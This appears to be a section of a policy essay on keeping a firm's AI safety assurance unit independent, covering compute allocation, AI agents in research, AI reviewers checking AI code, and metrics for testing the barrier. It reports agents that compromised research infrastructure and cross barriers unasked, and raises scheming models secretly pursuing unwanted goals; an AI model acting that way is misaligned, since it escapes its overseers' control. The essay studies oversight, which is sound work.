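Some of these evasions have simple remedies. Alder can publish the type of chips it supplied to the unit and the hours when they were available. OpenAI's pledge lacked that precision. Fortune (2024) reported that the superalignment team's computing power came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and one source said there were never any clear metrics. Rules against corridor talk and hints about future jobs would be much harder to enforce. A two-year wait before testers could take product jobs would weaken the hints, but it might also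 put off good recruits.

Stopping work on one model can shift it to others. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI imposed extra security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the next week, according to OpenAI, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers appear to have moved their experiments to models that the restrictions did not cover. If Alder's unit stops a model that leaks passwords, the order should therefore cover every model with the same flaw.

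### When agents do the research

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, though very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Headcount therefore no longer measures how much work each side of a firewall can do. If Alder's training teams ran ten agents per person and its assurance unit ran only three, the unit would stay independent but fall behind on the work it had to check, and its share of computing power would matter more than its share of staff.

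Agents also make checking less independent. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes, most of which Claude also writes. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. But two copies of one model may have the same blind spots, and giving them different managers won't change that. Stix and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which a company unknowingly gives research to a model that secretly pursues goals its developers don't want (a "scheming" model), or even replaces safety researchers with it.

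Alder's unit could have a different model check some of the work. An older Alder model might miss more, and using a rival's model could expose Alder's secrets, so the unit would still need people to review a sample.

Whoever writes an agent's instructions has more influence over it than salaries or shares, which don't tempt agents the way they tempt people. Kwon and Casper note that employees can sometimes change an internal system's instructions, behavioural guidelines and connections to other tools. Alder would have to prevent product staff from doing this to the unit's agents. It would also need technical limits on what agents can reach, because they may cross a barrier without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Agents are easier to supervise than people in one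 respect, because a company can log all their messages but can't log every corridor conversation.

Tests also become harder to time. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can modify internal systems continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Alder's unit could repeat its safety tests on that schedule, but a model that changes daily might become dangerous between tests.

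### How to tell whether the barrier works

A year without accidents would be weak evidence. Benton, formerly of Anthropic's safety team, thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Alder would need to measure what the unit finds and what happens to those findings.

One measure is the share of adverse findings that the unit publishes. If it records 40 serious flaws in a year and publishes 30, the share is 75%. Alder could raise this share by discouraging testers from recording flaws, so it should also pay an outside team to test the same models without seeing the unit's list. If the outside team finds 20 flaws and 10 of them are on the list, the unit has found about half of all the flaws. The total is then about 80, and the unit has published less than 40% of them. This estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams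 will probably find the obvious ones, so the true total is likely to be higher.

Delays are harder to interpret, because a year without any could mean that the models were safe or that the unit was timid. Alder should record every request for a delay, who decided on it and how long any delay lasted. If a serious flaw appears after a launch, an inspector can then check whether someone had already found it and asked for more time.

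For internal use, the most useful figure is the time between a model's first privileged task and the unit's first test of it. A model that works on its successor for three weeks before Noor sees it has bypassed the barrier. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and how long models work without human steering. If the share reviewed falls while models work unsteered for longer, the unit has more to check and less help from other staff.

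To detect pressure that logs don't record, Alder could compare how testers who later took product jobs rated flaws with how their colleagues rated the same flaws. If those who moved had been consistently more lenient, hopes of a better job were probably influencing their work, as they did among bank analysts. Alder has only 250 testers and product-harm researchers, so it might need several years of data or figures from other companies.

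Alder could also test the barrier with an experiment. It could choose half of its reports on minor flaws at random and let product managers comment on the drafts. Outside readers who didn't know which reports the managers had seen would then rate the severity of the first and final versions. If only the reports seen by managers became milder, without any change in their evidence, the barrier would be stopping real pressure. If both groups became milder by the same amount, the testers might be softening their reports unprompted, and Alder would have to look for the cause in their pay, careers or own managers.
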